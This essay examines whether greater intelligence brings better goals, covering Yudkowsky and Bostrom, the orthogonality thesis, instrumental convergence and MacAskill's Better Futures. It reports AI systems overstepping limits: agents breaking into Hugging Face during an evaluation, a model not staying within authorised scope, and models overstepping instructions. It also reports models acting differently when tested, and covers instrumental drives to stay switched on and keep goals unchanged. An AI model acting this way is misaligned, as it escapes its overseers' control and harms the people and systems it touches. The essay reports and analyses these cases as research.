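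Bostrom disagreed. In a message that Yudkowsky (1998) quotes, he pointed out that some very intelligent people are also very wicked. He thought a sufficiently intelligent being would probably recognise good and bad but might not act on what it knew, so designers should build in strong moral drives. Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that if designers told an AI to value human survival but defined "human" too rigidly, it might keep people alive for billions of years and forbid them to change themselves, even to relieve their boredom.

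The warning about badly specified goals was sound, and Bostrom (1998) admitted that a mistake could be disastrous. He answered that a superintelligence could work out what people mean by words such as "good", though designers would still have to give it the goal of acting accordingly. They could also add safeguards, such as letting democratic decisions overrule its other rules.

Yudkowsky's alternative also needed a specification, because he wanted the AI to look for "correct" answers and somebody would have had to decide what makes an answer about goals correct. The day after saying he had no clue, he suggested in the same discussion that objective morality might be "the set of choices made by an SI", meaning a superintelligence. Under that definition, anything a superintelligence does is right, so the definition would not protect anyone.

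### Why he changed his mind

He also had an argument that seemed to make the danger irrelevant, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of several essays from 2008 about his mistakes. The argument was that if life has no meaning, all outcomes are equally valuable, so building a superintelligence does no harm. If life has a meaning, people have failed to find it for thousands of years and need a superintelligence to find it for them. Building one is therefore right if anything is. *Singularity Analysis* (1998) uses the same reasoning about a superintelligence that becomes certain that all goals have zero value. He thought it would fall idle, but that this possibility "cancels out" when people decide where to put their effort.

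Suppose there is a 10% chance that life has an objective meaning and that a superintelligence would act on it, for a gain of 100 units. In the other 90% of cases nothing matters, so those cases count as zero in this argument. The expected gain is 10 units, and it would stay positive for any probability above zero.

In 2000, according to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he realized that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute, was presumably one of them. If people's preferences count, the other 90% of cases are no longer worth zero. A loss of 50 units in each would turn the expected gain of 10 into an expected loss of 35.

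Yudkowsky first treated the possibility that superintelligences wouldn't get their motives from pure logic as a minor problem, which he could solve with a fallback morality. But to write the fallback he had to describe goals in terms a computer could use, and his mysterious idea of rightness didn't help him do that. By 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he was treating benevolence as something designers have to build. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates his full change of mind to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and concluded that they would have killed him and everyone else. He decided that he wasn't ready to write the code.

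He now thinks his main error was to assume, without saying so, that what people mean by "right" is whatever logic would compel any possible mind to act. Even if such a logic existed, it might compel minds to do something horrible. The cancelling argument also proves too much, because it works just as well if every outcome is equally wonderful.

According to a summary of Yudkowsky's essay *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he saw these mistakes once he imagined an "optimization process", which is anything that steers the future towards a narrow range of outcomes. How well it steers doesn't determine which outcomes it steers towards. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name for the machine he wanted than artificial intelligence.

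His change of mind is weak evidence by itself, since someone who was confidently wrong at 18 can be confidently wrong later. But readers can check the flaws he found without trusting his judgement.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom set out the standard version of his side of the old dispute in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence "could in principle be combined" with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals.

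A machine could have one part that predicts the results of each possible action and another that scores those results. If the second part counts paperclips, the machine picks the action that leads to the most paperclips. If somebody replaced the paperclip count with a count of healthy children, the predictions would be just as good.

Bostrom also draws on a view associated with the philosopher David Hume, that beliefs don't move anyone to act without a desire. A person who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if he wants to stay dry. But Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. If some beliefs motivate people by themselves, a designer might still build a mind in which they don't, or one with a desire strong enough to outweigh them.

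He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind whose final goal is to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how common they are. A printer can print almost any word in almost any colour, yet most printed words are black. Similarly, the thesis would still be true if nearly all real AI systems had decent goals because their makers worked to produce them. Bostrom thinks we might predict a machine's goals from its designers' intentions or, if it is a copy of a human mind, from the person who was copied.

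So the thesis rules out relying on intelligence alone, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous. Yudkowsky, for example, gave the economist Bryan Caplan a list of claims about the risk and asked which he denied. Caplan (2016) readily agreed with the part of the first claim he found clear, that AIs are "not automatically nice".

The argument that a smarter machine could be dangerous needs a further claim, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. The same means are useful for many different final goals. These include gathering resources, staying switched on and keeping one's goals unchanged. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could harm people without any hostility, because they are made of atoms it could use. Whether real systems will pursue any goal that single-mindedly is a separate question about how people build them.

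### Would moral truth move every mind that grasped it?

Some philosophers hold that nobody can fully understand a moral truth without being moved by it. If they are right, a superintelligence that understood why cruelty is wrong would have at least some motive to avoid it. Yudkowsky explicitly denies this view in his short version of the orthogonality thesis, which Caplan quotes.

The best argument that a smarter machine would choose better goals comes from pain. A machine that could suffer would know directly that suffering is bad, as a person with toothache does, and might see that the same is true of other people's suffering. This is a real challenge to the idea that reasoning can only find the means to a goal. However, the machine would have to be conscious, which nobody knows how to establish. It would also have to care about pain that isn't its own, and understanding that pain is bad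 for someone else doesn't guarantee this, since a torturer understands it too.

Yudkowsky later invented a species to illustrate the opposite view. Carlsmith's *Deep atheism and AI risk* describes them as crystalline, insect-like aliens who eat their own suffering children. They endorse the practice on reflection and continue it even when they become able to stop. A story can't show that such minds are possible. Anyone who believes that understanding a moral truth motivates one to act on it will answer that the aliens have failed to understand something.

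That answer defends the claim by redefining "understand". If being moved by morality is part of understanding it, every mind that understands morality will be moved by it, by definition. But then we have no reason to expect a machine that is superb at prediction and planning to understand morality in this sense. It could describe human morality accurately, pass any ethics exam, and use what it knew to win people's trust, all without being moved by it.

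Even a machine motivated to act morally might not protect people, because the moral truth could require something that most of them would hate. The young Yudkowsky accepted this consequence. In his reply to Bostrom, he wrote that it would be immoral to make sure that superintelligences were kind to humans. He added in *Re: Socialism, Intelligence, and Posthumanity* (1999) that if it came down to "Us or Them", he would side with the superintelligences.

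### Two notions of intelligence

In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the argument for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. They say the claim that AI will surpass people and escape their control requires general intelligence, the broad human ability that includes thinking about what to aim for. The argument also claims that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, which they say is about instrumental intelligence, the ability only to find means. The two claims can't support a joint conclusion if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them.

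Müller and Cannon have a point about the wording. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Bostrom wrote before the orthogonality paper, defines a superintelligence as vastly better than the best human brains in practically every field, including "general wisdom". It sounds odd to say that something far wiser than any human might turn the world into paperclips. Anyone who uses this older definition for the first claim and the narrow one for the second makes the mistake Müller and Cannon describe.

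But a careful writer can use the narrow meaning of intelligence throughout. A machine that was far better than people at science, business and strategy could escape their control without being wise about which goals to pursue. It would need to know what people value to predict their behavior, but it could treat those values as facts about the world rather than as goals of its own.

Müller and Cannon think it implausible that a machine could reason so well about everything else and never question its own goal. In a reply, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) grants that a machine could question its goal but argues that it still might not change it. The machine has to judge any proposed change by its present goal, because that is the standard it has. If its goal is to make paperclips, it will recognize that it would make fewer of them with a different goal.

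So the charge works only against loose versions of the argument. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Does self-improvement lead to wisdom?

A more recent view is that a machine could not make itself much smarter without becoming wise. To improve itself it must distinguish good changes from bad ones, which takes judgement. It would eventually apply that judgement to its own goals, see that a goal such as making paperclips has no justification, and replace it with a better one. It would then protect people because it would appreciate complex and valuable things.

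The argument's weak step is inferring that a machine that can judge changes to itself can also judge its goals. A chess program can test a change to its own code by playing a thousand games and counting the wins. This works because winning is already the goal, but it doesn't show whether winning at chess is worth anything. There is also no contradiction in having a goal without further justification, just as people enjoy music without being able to prove that they should.

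The view is right that a machine's goals may change as it improves itself. A system with vague or conflicting goals would have to resolve them somehow. *Comparative AI disasters* (1999) describes a case that Yudkowsky invented to criticise Bostrom's approach, in which an AI starts with the built-in goal of maximising joy. When it redesigns the way it represents goals, it may decide that this one is left over from bad programming and drop it. The case is a good objection to the assumption that a machine's goals will stay fixed, but it gives no reason to expect wiser goals, because an AI can drop the goal of joy by accident without becoming wiser.

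It also matters whose idea of wisdom the machine would arrive at. In one version of the view, the wise machine would preserve selected human populations on a scale it considered suitable for human flourishing, but the people it left out would reasonably disagree that this was wise.

In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel accepts that superintelligent AI might well cause human extinction, but thinks people could design it to be humble, cautious and multilateral. A humble machine would doubt its own moral conclusions, which would help if its designers had made mistakes. Unlike the argument from self-improvement, his proposal relies on the designers to give the machine these traits.

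### A good future may be a small target

MacAskill argues in the essay series *Better Futures* (2025), partly co-written with Moorhouse, that even if machines do what people want and nobody dies, a rich, safe and technologically mature civilisation could still fail to achieve most of the value it could.

He divides the value of the future into two factors, the chance that civilisation survives and how good the future is if it does. The second factor runs from 0, for a future no better than early extinction, to 1, for the best that people could realistically achieve. A future scores 0.5 if it is as good as an even gamble between those two. If the chance of survival is 80% and surviving futures score 0.1 on average, the expected score is 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it only to 0.1, while doubling the quality of surviving futures would raise it to 0.16.

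MacAskill and Moorhouse defend the low figure for quality by arguing that one serious moral mistake could cancel most of the value of a future that sounds close to ideal, with peace, health and plenty. Some slave-owning societies were prosperous and proud of their achievements. A future society might be happy and free but own billions of conscious digital workers who suffer, or it might fail to create most of the good lives it had room for.

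If value is the product of several independent factors, small failures compound quickly. A civilisation that achieves 70% of what is possible on each of five factors gets only about 17% of the total possible value (0.7⁵), and one that scores zero on any factor gets none.

The target is also narrow if value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use. Suppose the best use of a star's energy produces 100 units of value and an ordinary pleasant use produces 1. A civilisation that gives 10% of its stars to the best use and 90% to pleasant ones gets about 11% of the value it could have had.

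### Would people agree, or trade?

People might still reach such a target if most of them came to agree on what was best, were right about it, and acted on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt this will happen by default. People agree today about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose, but a very rich civilisation would have to decide what to do with them. If there are no objective moral truths, careful reflection may move people with different values further apart. If there are such truths, people might learn them from superintelligent advisers and still prefer to do something else.

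They are more hopeful about trade. Suppose one group owns 90% of all resources and cares mainly about its own surroundings, while the other owns 10% and wants to do whatever is morally best anywhere in the universe. The small group could give up its share of nearby land in exchange for rights to distant galaxies that the large group hardly cares about. Both would get most of what they want, even though only a minority was trying to do good.

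Such a trade requires that some people care about the right things and have something to offer, so a dictatorship could prevent it altogether. Two groups also have little to exchange if both want to fill every galaxy with their favourite kind of life. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry particularly about threats. Someone who knows that the minority hates suffering could threaten to create vast amounts of it unless the minority meets their demands. Every threat carried out makes the world worse, and every successful one encourages more. Greater intelligence might help people find more effective threats as well as better trades.

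Critics can object to the scale itself. Many people think that after a certain point extra good lives matter less and less, so a flourishing planet would already be near the top. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some views of this kind still place few futures near the top, for example if a small proportion of terrible lives weighs heavily against the good ones. This reply doesn't cover every such view, and someone who thinks a happy, just society is nearly as good as anything could be has little reason to accept their conclusion.

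If there are no objective moral truths, it is unclear whose values determine how much value a civilisation has missed. A future that scores 0.1 by one person's standards may score 0.9 by another's. That weakens the claim that the future will be poor by every standard, but each person can still expect most futures to fall well short of their own standards.

Another practical objection is that we can be fairly sure preventing extinction has lasting effects, while an attempt to improve the values of people a thousand years from now may have none, or may make a present-day mistake permanent. MacAskill answers that advanced AI could make institutions last far longer than they ever have, because machines could enforce a constitution indefinitely without their goals changing. He therefore recommends delaying irreversible decisions and preventing any small group from seizing power. These precautions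 don't depend on knowing what the best future is, so they are easier to defend than the low scores.

### How AI systems behave

Evidence from AI systems is mixed on whether ability and good behaviour go together. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans asked language models questions that many people answer wrongly, such as ones about popular superstitions. The largest models were generally the least truthful. They had learned to imitate human writing more accurately, including its mistakes.

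Later models behave much better by many measures. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, calls it the best-aligned model Anthropic had released by nearly every measure. An aligned model behaves as its developers intend. The system card also says that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any Anthropic had released.

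A more capable model can fail less often and still cause more harm in total, because it does more work and can do more damage when it fails. Suppose an old model acts harmfully in one task out of 1,000 and a new one in one out of 5,000. If people give the new model ten times as many tasks, and each failure does ten times as much harm, the total harm will be 20 times as great.

AI can also help to correct bad behaviour. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI systems that carry out research had mitigated ten alignment failures. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that capable AI will make later AI safer. It shows that capable systems can pursue a good aim they are assigned, but not that they would have chosen it themselves.

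Other events that year are harder to square with the idea that behaviour improves with ability. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. In September, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Astra was a newer version of the model that had nearly saturated the hardest level of FrontierMath.

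### Why trained behaviour says little about intelligence

This evidence shows little about the effect of intelligence itself, because developers change several things at once. A new model usually has both more computing power behind it and more training in how to behave, so if it behaves better than the last one, the training may be the only reason. Failures are also hard to attribute to intelligence. A model may overstep its instructions because its training rewarded finishing the task, and a less able model with the same training might not have been able to overstep them.

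An accident at OpenAI shows that training can greatly change a model's behaviour without reducing its ability. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). A programming error reversed the reward, so the model learned to write whatever people would rate lowest. The raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, in fluent English. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the training had finished. The model was tiny by current standards, but its ability to write fluently did not lead it to a better goal.

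Published results are a selected sample. When a company holds back a model that behaves badly, the models it releases look better as a group than all the models it trained. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, and good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model would act differently elsewhere.

To separate the effects of intelligence and training, researchers could give the same behavioural training to models of very different ability, and different behavioural training to copies of a single model. They would then need to observe all the models in situations the training hadn't covered. If the more able models consistently behaved better there, even after training that rewarded bad behaviour, that would be evidence that intelligence improves aims. If each copy kept doing what its training had rewarded, its aims would have come from its developers.
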